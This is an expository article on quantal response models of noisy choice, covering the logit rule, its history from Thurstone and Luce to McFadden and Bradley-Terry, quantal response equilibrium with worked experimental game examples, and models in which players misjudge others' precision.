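# Quantal response models and agents that predict their own noisy choices

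## Noisy choice and the problem of predicting it

Quantal response models are mathematical models of agents that choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. "Quantal" means that the agent chooses one item from a list, such as a job or a route to work, rather than an amount that can vary smoothly. Psychologists and statisticians built the first such models to describe single decisions, and game theorists later applied them to cases where several people decide at once. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula to select actions for artificial agents and to infer what people want from their choices.

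The value of an action often depends on what somebody else will do, or on what the agent itself will do next. If those choices are noisy, the agent needs some idea of how noisy they are before it can tell which action is good now. A chess player short of time may steer towards a dull position because she expects to blunder in a sharp one, even though perfect play in the sharp one would win. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) starts from the observation that people in sport, business and politics adjust what they do in anticipation of mistakes, including their own.

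The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected payoff of 3. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action it could take in a given situation. If the agent never errs, its policy puts all the probability on the best action, or splits it among equally good ones, while a noisy agent's policy also gives some probability to worse actions.

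### The logit rule

The most common model of a noisy policy is the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. An agent following it chooses an option with expected payoff u with probability proportional to exp(λu). To get the actual probabilities, one computes exp(λu) for every option and divides each result by the total:

P(a) = exp(λu_a) / Σ_b exp(λu_b)

The precision λ measures how strongly choice responds to payoff. At λ = 0, the agent picks uniformly at random. As λ grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

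With two options the formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by exp(λu₁) gives

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u₁ − u₂)))

and the payoffs now appear only as a difference. An agent choosing between payoffs of 4 and 3 behaves exactly like one choosing between 104 and 103. The same holds for longer lists, because adding a constant to every payoff multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. When the better of two options is ahead by 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

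| Precision λ | Probability of the better option | Probability of the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Since λ multiplies the payoff difference, errors that lose more payoff are rarer. At λ = 1, an agent picks an option that is worse by 0.1 about 47% of the time, and one that is worse by 5 less than 1% of the time. This is the main difference between the logit rule and a cruder model in which the agent picks at random a fixed share of the time.

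Because λ multiplies the payoff difference, its value is meaningful only relative to the unit of payoff. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every difference a hundred times larger, so a precision of 2 becomes 0.02 for the same behaviour. Choices alone also can't separate λ from the payoff difference. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time might face a difference of 1 with a precision of 1, or a difference of one half with a precision of 2. An experimenter who sets the payments knows the differences and can solve for λ, but an observer who does not know what the person values can recover only the product.

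Precision goes by several names. Economists mostly write it λ, while machine-learning papers write β and often call it the inverse temperature. The term "inverse temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, gives the probabilities of a system's possible states. As *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) notes, 1/β is the physical temperature there, so a "hot" agent is a noisy one. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, researchers call a person Boltzmann-rational if they assume that she chooses by the logit rule with respect to her true reward. They usually call β the rationality parameter, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) call it "decision precision" in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making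 in Large Language Models*, where they fit a model of noisy choice to language models playing social dilemmas.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person comparing the same two specimens, such as weights or samples of handwriting, on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate around a most common value, and he defined his scale of measurement so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The observer reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The fluctuations often reverse the order of specimens that lie close together on the scale, but hardly ever do so for specimens that lie far apart.

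In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, placed a condition directly on the choice probabilities, without assuming hidden impressions. Under this choice axiom, as stated in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024), the probability of choosing an item from a menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller menu containing the item, times the probability of choosing the item when only the smaller menu is offered. The axiom implies that every item has a positive strength v and is chosen with probability v divided by the sum of the strengths on the menu. It also implies that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

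Goeree and colleagues give two reasons not to use payoffs directly as strengths. The formula breaks down when payoffs are negative, and it responds to changes that ought not to matter. For example, payoffs of 4 and 3 give the better option a probability of 0.57, but adding 100 to both payoffs lowers this to 0.50. Setting v = exp(λu) removes both problems and produces the logit rule.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a deeper reason for the exponential as part of a longer proof. Suppose that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values, and that the better option always gets the higher probability. With three options a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, while the value difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences. The function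 that converts differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials, exp(λd), where d is the difference and λ is positive. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, many other S-shaped curves would satisfy the same condition.

Thurstone's and Luce's theories make almost identical predictions for comparisons of two items, as Luce himself noticed. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts an earlier result by Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley that Thurstone's model yields Luce's rule exactly, for menus of any size, if the fluctuations follow a double exponential distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) instead of a normal one. Yellott then proved that, among models with independent and identically distributed fluctuations,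 no other distribution does this once the choices include triples as well as pairs. The logit rule therefore also describes an agent that adds an independent double exponential term to each option's payoff and chooses the option with the largest total. The wider the spread of these terms, the lower λ is.

In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a working method for studying the choices of populations, such as how people travel to work. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that one person who draws fresh tastes before every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, from which the researcher picks someone at random and asks once. Economists could therefore use the psychologists' formula while still assuming that each person maximises utility. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel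 McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their economics prize, explains that the psychologists took individual choice to be intrinsically probabilistic, whereas McFadden took it to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know.

McFadden also acknowledged the rule's best-known weakness, which the economist Gérard Debreu had raised in 1960. Suppose people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, and a second bicycle is then added that differs only in colour. Most of those who wanted the pony will still want it, so the pony should keep about half of the choices while the two bicycles share the rest. But the logit rule gives each of the three a third. Its predictions therefore depend on how the modeller chooses to list the options, because adding a near-duplicate lowers the predicted probability of every other option.

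The two-option case is called the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In this model, item i beats item j with probability v_i/(v_i + v_j), which is Luce's rule for a menu of two and, with v = exp(λu), the two-option logit formula above. The model now has a large role in training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit scores to the answers so that differences in score predict which one people prefer. The standard version uses a single fixed β for all the comparisons.

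### Mistakes or changing tastes

The random term in the second description of the logit rule can stand for two different things, which Ke (2018) distinguishes in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*.

On the mistake reading, each option has a fixed value u, but the chooser sees only u plus a random error. She picks the option that looks best, which is sometimes not the best one. Alignment researchers usually have this reading in mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, uses Boltzmann rationality to represent an inability to optimise the true reward.

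On the taste-shock reading, an option's value to the chooser at the moment of choice is u plus a random shock, and she always picks the option with the highest value. Her behaviour looks random only to an observer who cannot see the shocks.

Someone who orders coffee on seven days out of ten and tea on the other three may always prefer coffee and sometimes press the wrong button, or she may want tea on those three days. The same λ fits both explanations equally well, and as Ke points out, they cannot be distinguished from a record of one-off choices. The difference shows once she has to value a whole set of options in advance. Outside knowledge can still favour one explanation. When an observer compares two of Thurstone's weights, the same one is always heavier, so picking the other is a mistake, whereas a commuter who takes the bus on rainy days probably has not made one.

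### Which choices an agent has to predict

An agent may need to predict other agents' choices, its own later choices, or choices that it has already made but cannot see.

Game theory has traditionally dealt with predicting other agents, and its standard tool is the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Players in a Nash equilibrium make no errors, since each responds perfectly to what the others actually do.

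The centipede game, which Goeree and colleagues use as an example, shows how much can depend on that assumption. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of the money, which ends the game, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and switches which player can take the larger one. The first player can take $4 and leave $1. If she passes, the second player can take $8 and leave her $2. If she is certain that he will take, she should take first. Working backwards from a known final turn shows that the first player takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium. In laboratory experiments, fewer than 10% of first players do.

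Simple arithmetic helps explain their behaviour. Suppose that the first player could take $16 on her next turn. If she passes now, she gets $2 if the second player takes and $16 if he passes too. On average, this is better than taking a certain $4 if the chance of his passing exceeds one in seven. He might pass by mistake, out of generosity, or because he hopes for more himself. Whatever the cause, a fairly small departure from perfect play by him changes her best choice from taking to passing. He has to make a similar guess about her, and quantal response equilibrium, the subject of the next section, requires all such guesses to be right.

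An agent's own later choices matter whenever a decision has several steps. Ke models a person who first picks a menu and then picks an option from it. Both choices are noisy, and when she picks the menu, she correctly anticipates the noise in her second choice. Anticipating the noise does not prevent mistakes. Ke's example is an investor who knows roughly how often she invests badly and how much it tends to cost her, but not which of her next investments will be bad. She can still allow for those errors when she decides which opportunities to open up to herself.

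An agent may also have to predict a choice it has already made, if it has forgotten what it chose. Suppose someone finds a bill on her desk and cannot remember whether she has paid it. She knows that she pays nine out of ten bills when they arrive and overlooks the tenth. Paying twice would cost her a $5 fee to recover the money, and not paying at all would cost her a $50 penalty. Paying now has an expected cost of 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and leaving the bill alone has an expected cost of 0.1 × $50 = $5, so she should pay. If she believed that she never overlooks a bill, she would put it away. Her earlier choice is settled, but because she cannot remember it, she has to use her own error rate to estimate the probability that she paid.

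## How noisy choices and beliefs about them settle into equilibrium

When several people decide at once and all choose by the logit rule, each one's choice probabilities depend on what she expects from the others, and theirs on what they expect from her. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, gave this circular problem a solution, which they called quantal response equilibrium (QRE). One can build it up in steps:

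1. Each player has beliefs, meaning a probability for every action that every other player might take. From these she works out the expected payoff of each of her own actions.
2. The logit rule, for a given precision λ, turns her expected payoffs into probabilities for her actions.
3. The players are in equilibrium if the probabilities from step 2 equal the beliefs from step 1, for every player and every action.

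Players in a QRE still make mistakes, but they know how often the others make them. Each player's perceived precision λ̂, the precision she attributes to the others, therefore equals their true λ. Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs, so QRE differs from it only in how players respond to their beliefs. On the taste-shock reading, a logit QRE is an ordinary equilibrium among perfect maximisers who each privately know their own shocks.

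McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists in a game with finitely many players and actions. Steps 1 and 2 convert any set of beliefs into a set of choice probabilities. This conversion is continuous, meaning that a small change in the beliefs produces only a small change in the probabilities. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one set of beliefs therefore matches the choice probabilities it produces, and those probabilities are a QRE.

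They also showed that logit QRE approach Nash equilibria as λ grows without bound, since the probability of choosing anything but a best response falls to zero. In almost every game, an unbroken path of equilibria leads from uniformly random play at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium.

Following the path is one way to choose among Nash equilibria when a game has more than one. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two players each decide whether to make an extra effort, which costs 0.4 and brings in 1 only if the other player makes it too. The game has one Nash equilibrium in which both make the effort and another in which neither does. At λ = 1 there is only one QRE, in which each player makes the effort 53% of the time. At λ = 10 there are three, in which each player makes the effort about 2%, about 33% and over 99% of the time. The path from uniform play leads to the high-effort equilibrium,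 because a player who expects the other to make the effort half the time expects it to bring in 0.5, more than the 0.4 it costs. If the effort cost 0.6, the path would lead to the low-effort equilibrium instead.

### A lopsided game of matching pennies

In an experiment Jack Ochs published in 1995, one player (Row) chose Up or Down while the other (Column) chose Left or Right. Row won if the outcome was Up-Left or Down-Right, and Column won otherwise. Row's prize for Up-Left was four times her prize for Down-Right. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, and *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces their calculation. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

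| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.114, 0 | 0, 1.114 |
| Down | 0, 1.114 | 0.2785, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise. Row randomises only if Up and Down give her the same expected payoff, which requires Column to play Left 20% of the time. Column randomises only if Row plays Up half the time. Row's probability of playing Up therefore depends on Column's payoffs, not her own. If Row's prize for Up-Left were only 0.2785, Column would play Left half the time, but Row would still play Up half the time.

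To find a QRE, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up beats Down by 1.114q − 0.2785(1 − q) = 1.3925q − 0.2785 on average, and Left beats Right by 1.114(1 − 2p). The logit rule then gives two equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1.3925q − 0.2785)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.114λ(1 − 2p)))

No formula solves the equations exactly, but at λ = 1.5 a few rounds of guessing come close. If Row expects Left half of the time, she plays Up 65% of the time. Column, expecting 65%, plays Left 38% of the time, and Row, expecting 38%, plays Up 59% of the time. In the next round Column plays Left 42% of the time and Row plays Up 62% of the time. The guesses converge to 61% for Up and 41% for Left, where each player's belief about the other is correct.

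Row now favours Up, the action with the large prize. If she played Up only half of the time, Left and Right would give Column equal payoffs, and as a logit chooser he would play each half of the time. Up's expected payoff would then be four times Down's, so Row would play Up more often. As she does, Column plays Right more often, which makes Up less attractive. He can't cancel Up's advantage completely, because Row would then go back to playing Up half of the time and he would have no reason to favour Right.

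In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) prove that this own-payoff effect does not depend on the logit formula. They assume only that players choose an action more often when it becomes more profitable. Suppose that Row's large prize increases but she does not play Up more often. Column then has no reason to play Left less often. Up therefore offers a bigger prize that is at least as likely as before, so Row must play it more often, which contradicts the supposition.

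The table compares the frequencies that Ochs observed with the QRE that fits each block of periods best.

| Periods | Up, observed | Left, observed | Best-fitting λ | Up, QRE | Left, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

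In the first 48 periods, Row played Up more than half the time and Column played Left well over 20% of the time. Both departures from Nash equilibrium are in the direction QRE predicts. QRE initially overstates the size of Row's departure, by nine percentage points in the opening block.

The λ in the last row is infinite because the Nash equilibrium was the closest fit the model could produce, not because the players had learned to play perfectly. Column was still playing Left often enough to make Up the better action for Row, yet Row played Up less than half of the time, and no value of λ produces that combination. Turocy applied a different estimation method to the same four periods and got λ = 0, which means purely random play.

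### How expected noise moves prices

Noise pulls play towards the middle in matching pennies, but an experiment on pricing gives evidence that QRE does more than blur the Nash prediction. In *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study of Imperfect Price Competition*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (2002) had pairs of people act as firms, each choosing a price between 60 and 160 without seeing the other's. The lower-priced firm sold one unit. The higher-priced firm had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction α of a unit. In one treatment α was 0.2, so the higher-priced firm lost most of its sales, and in the other it was 0.8.

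If a firm knows its rival's price for certain, it should always charge slightly less. It gives up almost nothing on the price and sells a whole unit instead of a fraction. This is true for any α below 1, so the only Nash equilibrium in both treatments is for both firms to charge 60.

A firm that is unsure of its rival's price has to weigh a gain against a loss. Write F(p) for the probability that the rival charges less than p, and f(p) for the probability density at p. Raising the price slightly above p changes expected profit at the rate

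1 − F(p) − (1 − α) p f(p)

The first part, 1 − F(p), is the chance that the rival charges more, in which case the firm earns more on its unit by raising its price. The rest is the expected loss from raising its price above that of a rival who charges almost the same. Suppose the firm charges 120 and thinks its rival is equally likely to charge any price from 60 to 160. The gain is 0.4 in both treatments. The loss is 0.2 × 120/100 = 0.24 when α is 0.8, so the firm should charge more, and 0.8 × 120/100 = 0.96 when α is 0.2, so it should charge less.

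When α is 0.8, firms that expect scattered prices tend to charge high ones, and firms that expect high prices have even less reason to set low ones. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues start from uniform beliefs, compute the logit responses, use those as the new beliefs and repeat until the distribution stops changing. They use λ = 0.12, which Capra and her co-authors had estimated in an earlier experiment with a different game, the traveller's dilemma.

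| Sales of the dearer firm (α) | Nash price | Average observed price | Average QRE price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 68 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 121 | 128 |

Completely random prices would average 110, so mixing Nash play with any amount of uniform noise gives an average between 60 and 110, below the observed 121. Players' responses to the noise they expect account for the rest. QRE predicts averages that are too high in both treatments, by 10 and 7, but it places one near the bottom of the range and the other above the midpoint, using a precision parameter that was not fitted to these data.

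The players did not start in equilibrium. When α was 0.2, the average price in the first round was 88, close to the best reply to a rival who picks prices at random. The average fell as players saw what others charged. QRE describes where such a process ends, so it suits games that people have had the chance to learn.

When players expect noise in each other's choices, the predicted effect of group size can also reverse. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group gets a benefit if at least one person pays a cost. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, nobody volunteers in the symmetric Nash equilibrium 12.5% of the time in a group of three and 22% of the time in a group of twelve. In the experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, groups with no volunteers became steadily rarer as group size rose from three to twelve. At the precision estimated from those data, each person in a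 QRE volunteers at least about 10% of the time however large the group is, so the chance that nobody volunteers approaches zero in very large groups.

### Whether QRE can fit anything

By the early 2000s, researchers had fitted QRE to many settings, including auctions, bargaining and coordination games. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how strongly a good fit supports the model. The general definition of QRE only requires the random shocks added to expected payoffs to average zero. The logit rule comes from a special case in which the shocks are independent and follow a double exponential distribution. They proved that QRE can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action some probability in any single game, if the shocks may have different distributions for different actions or may depend on one another.

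Goeree and colleagues give a simple version of the construction in a 2005 paper that responded to an early draft. Suppose that someone choosing between options worth 1 and 2 picks the worse one 90% of the time. Let the better option's shock always be 0. Let the worse option's shock be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the worse option then appears to be worth 3, so the chooser takes it.

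Giving both shocks the same distribution does not help if they can depend on each other. For example, the better option's shock could be drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, and the worse option's shock could be that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is over 20. Both shocks are then uniform on the same range, and subtracting 10 from each makes them average zero. But the worse option's shock is 2 higher nine times out of ten, which is enough for that option to be chosen.

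The same method works for games of any size. The observed frequencies determine each player's expected payoff from each action, so each player faces a one-person choice between options of known value. The modeller can then choose the shocks to fit each player separately.

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) shocks rule out both constructions. With two actions, neither shock is then more likely to be the larger, so the player picks each action half of the time when the payoffs are equal, and never picks the worse one more than half of the time. Almost all applications of QRE had assumed i.i.d. shocks already. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues go further and drop the shocks altogether. They define a regular QRE as an equilibrium in which the players' response rules satisfy four axioms:

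- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- Monotonicity: the player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

These axioms leave the exact response curve open but exclude most outcomes. In Ochs's game, if Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, Up is the better action and Row must play it more than half the time. Right is then better for Column, who must play Left less than half the time. Assuming that Column plays Left less than 20% of the time leads to a contradiction. Apart from the boundary, the allowed region therefore has Left between 20% and 50% and Up above 50%, which is 15% of all possible combinations. The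 first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this region and the last falls outside. Requiring the logit rule with one λ for both players shrinks the region to a curve, along which Up never exceeds about 62%.

This only partly answers the claim that QRE can fit anything. In some games even the logit version excludes little. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it can match any rate of cooperation below one half if the researcher can choose λ after seeing the data. Haile and colleagues also point out that the i.i.d. assumption needs a separate justification. Similar actions, like the two bicycles that differ only in colour, may well have similar errors, and errors may grow with the size of the payoffs. Monotonicity can fail for quite ordinary shocks. If the worst of three options has a much more variable shock than the other two, a player may pick it fairly often and the middle one almost never.

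Haile and colleagues therefore recommend comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same. In one of their tests, a researcher changes the payoffs, lets people play again, and works out from the new frequencies how much each action's expected payoff has changed. The researcher then ranks a player's actions from the largest rise to the largest fall. If QRE holds, the probability of the top action must not have fallen, nor the combined probability of the top two, the top three, and so on. The test does not require the shocks to be i.i.d. or to follow any particular formula.

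Holding the distribution fixed has had mixed results. The model did well in the price experiment with a λ taken from another game. But Haile and colleagues cite an auction study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a common distribution across treatments, and a matching pennies study in which they could fit the data only after allowing for risk aversion. Whether λ is stable across games is a separate problem for anyone estimating it.

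The own-payoff effect follows from every regular QRE and contradicts Nash equilibrium, so observing it supports the theory. The price averages also support it, because λ came from other data. The close match in periods 33–48 of Ochs's experiment is much weaker evidence, because the λ of 3.31 was estimated from those same 16 periods.

### Tighter axioms and a precision that nobody has to fit

Regular QRE lets every player have a different response curve, while the logit rule fixes the curve's shape. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, study a version in between. To the four axioms of regular QRE, they add the requirements that all players with the same number of actions share one response rule, and that this rule depends only on payoff differences, not on the actions' names. When everyone has two actions, this amounts to requiring that a player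 with a larger gap between the expected payoffs of her actions favour the better one more strongly. In their examples, this condition removes more than half of the outcomes that regular QRE allows.

It changes the conclusion about the early periods in Ochs's data. The first block fails because Row had more at stake than Column (0.23 cents against 0.06) but split her choices more evenly (53 to 47 against 63 to 37). The second block fails in the same way, though by less, and the third passes. Unless chance produced the pattern, the people playing Row were noisier at first than those playing Column. Friedman and Mauersberger tested their version on two other sets of matching pennies experiments and found that it did nearly as well as regular QRE despite its narrower predictions. Where it failed, one role was again noisier than the other, and they favour the explanation that some roles are more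 complex to play.

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2023) instead removes λ as a free parameter. McKelvey and Palfrey expected λ to rise with experience, because people who play a game repeatedly get better estimates of what each action pays. If nothing stopped this rise, play would end at a Nash equilibrium. Compte argues that the estimates improve only while the other players' behaviour stays stable, and that a higher λ can make that behaviour unstable. His procedure starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps. At each step, players respond repeatedly to each other's latest choice probabilities, as in the rounds of guessing above. The procedure stops when these responses no longer settle, and the last stable QRE is the prediction.

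In Ochs's game the responses settle at λ = 1.5, but above about 2.5 they swing further and further from the equilibrium. Compte's procedure would therefore stop at about 2.5 and predict that Row plays Up 62% of the time and Column plays Left 34%. Over all 52 periods, Ochs's players chose Up 56% of the time and Left 35%, compared with 50% and 20% in the Nash equilibrium. The prediction is almost exact for Column but too high for Row. The procedure fits no parameter to the data, and its predictions would stay the same if the experimenter multiplied all the payoffs by ten, whereas those from a fixed λ would change.

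Compte finds that the method's predictions are consistent with the data for the centipede game and the traveller's dilemma. The method did poorly on one version of a game in which players request an amount of money between 11 and 20, until he assumed that a fixed share of players ask for 20. If players move only part of the way towards their new response each time, play remains stable at higher values of λ, and the predictions are closer to Nash equilibrium.

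## When players misjudge how noisy others are

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players know how noisy the others are. People new to a game have had no chance to learn this and may guess wrong. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, dropped the assumption by giving each player two parameters, her own precision λ and the precision λ̂ she attributes to her opponent. The player predicts her opponent's choices using the logit rule at λ̂, calculates the expected payoff of each of her own actions, and then chooses by the logit rule at λ. If λ̂ equals the opponent's true precision, the model reduces to ordinary QRE.

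Weizsäcker fitted two versions of this model to three sets of experimental data on two-person games and let both numbers differ from subject to subject. On average, subjects played as if they underestimated their opponents' rationality, by a statistically significant margin.

### How a wrong λ̂ reverses a choice

Suppose Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Down pays Row 3 whatever Column does. Up pays her 4 if he plays Left and nothing if he plays Right, so Up is better when the chance of Left is above 75%. Column earns 1 more from Left than from Right whatever Row does, so his chance of playing Left depends only on his precision. The table shows what Row does if her own precision is 2.

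| Row's λ̂ for Column | Chance of Left she expects | Expected payoff of Up | Chance that she plays Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.49 | 26% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.92 | 46% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.52 | 74% |
| infinite | 100% | 4.00 | 88% |

If Column's true precision is also 2, a Row player who knows this plays Up 74% of the time. A Row player who thinks Column's precision is 0.5 plays Up only 26% of the time, although she responds just as strongly to her own expected payoffs.

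A low λ could not have the same effect. If Row's beliefs are correct, more noise moves the frequency of Up from 74% towards 50% but never below it. Column plays Left 88% of the time, so Up is the better action for Row, and in every regular QRE Row plays the better action more than half the time. A frequency of 26% must therefore come from something QRE leaves out. That could be wrong beliefs or risk aversion, since Down is the safe action.

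An experimenter can't infer both λ and λ̂ from a single frequency. Row would also play Up 26% of the time if her own precision were 1.02 and she thought Column chose completely at random. To separate the two cases, the experimenter has to change the payoffs. If Down paid 2.2 instead of 3, the Row player with λ = 2 and λ̂ = 0.5 would play Up 64% of the time, and the one with λ = 1.02 and λ̂ = 0 would play it 45% of the time.

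### Players who cannot imagine better players

The example is simple because Column does not care what Row does. In most games he does care, so Row also needs some idea of what he expects from her. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) handles this with a model called subjective heterogeneous QRE. Each player has a type, which is her precision, and a strategy gives the choice probabilities for every possible type. All players know the strategies, so they agree about what a person with a precision of 2 would do in a given role, but they may disagree about how common such people are.

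Write p(a | λ) for the probability that an opponent of type λ chooses action a, and f̂(λ) for the player's own belief about how common each type is. She then expects action a with probability

∫ p(a | λ) f̂(λ) dλ

and makes a logit response, at her own λ, to the payoffs that follow from these expectations. The players are in equilibrium if the responses of all the types reproduce the strategies that everybody knows.

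Different assumptions about f̂ give different models. If every player's f̂ is the true distribution, the model differs from ordinary QRE only in that players vary in precision. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) studied self-centred beliefs, where each player is certain that everyone else has exactly her own precision. Rogers and colleagues consider Weizsäcker's model similar because his players are also certain of their opponent's precision, though they may believe it differs from their own.

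Without some restriction on f̂, the model would allow a very wide range of behavior. Rogers and colleagues most closely study a restriction called truncated QRE, in which a player believes nobody's precision exceeds some bound. Her f̂ is the true distribution with everything above the bound cut off and the rest scaled up to add to 1. The bound rises with her own precision, so more precise players also have more accurate beliefs.

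Suppose that a quarter of the people in each role of the example have a precision of 0, a quarter 1, a quarter 2 and a quarter 3, and that each person can imagine only people with a lower precision than her own. Column plays Left 77% of the time on average, so Up is worth 3.06 to Row, slightly more than Down. A Row player with a precision of 3 imagines only the three lower types, so she expects Left 70% of the time and values Up at 2.82. The types below her expect Left even less often. The three types that respond to payoffs play Up between 25% and 37% of the time, so they all favour the worse action.

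Rogers and colleagues give several reasons why people might have such beliefs. If someone can work out what a better player would do, she will usually want to do it herself. Psychologists have also found that people are often overconfident about their relative skill. And thinking through more types of opponent takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

Their model allows the bound to lie above a player's own precision, so she can imagine people somewhat more precise than herself, unlike theories in which players consider only opponents less capable than themselves. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) proposes a way to identify people who believe that their opponent can reason further than they can, and tests it in an experiment.

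### The cognitive hierarchy as a limit

The best-known downward-looking theory is the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004. It sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take instead of by how noisy they are. Level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Players at every higher level best respond to a mixture of the levels below them, in their true relative proportions. In the closely related level-k model, a player thinks everyone else is exactly one level below her.

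Rogers and colleagues obtain the cognitive hierarchy from truncated QRE in three steps:

1. Let precision take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and call a player with precision kγ a level-k player.
2. Let each player imagine all the levels below her own and no others.
3. Let γ grow without bound. Level-0 players still choose at random, but everyone else's choices approach best responses.

If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the result is the standard cognitive hierarchy model. The predictions converge in almost every finite game.

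In the example, a level-1 Row player expects Left half of the time and plays Down. Suppose people take 1.5 steps on average. The Poisson distribution puts 22% of people at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 Row player therefore thinks that 40% of Column players choose at random and 60% always play Left. She expects Left 80% of the time, so she values Up at 3.2 and plays it. Players at higher levels also play Up.

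QRE and the cognitive hierarchy are therefore opposite extremes. QRE explains departures from Nash equilibrium by noise in players' responses and assumes they judge others correctly, while in the cognitive hierarchy everyone above level 0 misjudges others but responds without noise. In an experiment with 17 matrix games, Rogers and colleagues found evidence of downward-looking beliefs in some games but not all.

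The same subjects also played a betting game, in which it is easier to see the misjudgement. One of four states, A to D, was drawn with equal probability. If both players bet, they got these payoffs in cents:

| State | Payoff to Player 1 | Payoff to Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either declined, each got 36 on average. Player 1 knew only whether the state was A or B, or C or D. Player 2 could identify A and D but could not tell B from C.

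In the first pair, a Player 1 who ignores her opponent expects an average of 37 from betting, so she bets. But in state A, Player 2 knows he would get only 3 and declines, so her bet goes ahead only in B, where she loses. If she realises this and declines, Player 2 should decline when he knows only that the state is B or C, because his bet would go ahead only in C. Player 1 should then decline in the second pair too, because her bet would go ahead only in D. Player 2 still gains by offering to bet in D, but the players never both bet.

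People still bet often. Player 2 rarely made a mistake when he knew the state, betting 5.5% of the time in A and 96.7% in D. When he could not tell B from C, he bet about 45% of the time. At that rate, betting on the first pair would have been profitable for Player 1 only if Player 2 bet in A at least 42% of the time. Some of Player 1's bets were no doubt ordinary noise, but truncated QRE, which allows for both noise and misjudgement, fitted the data better than either QRE or the cognitive hierarchy.

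### Separate precisions in a much larger set of games

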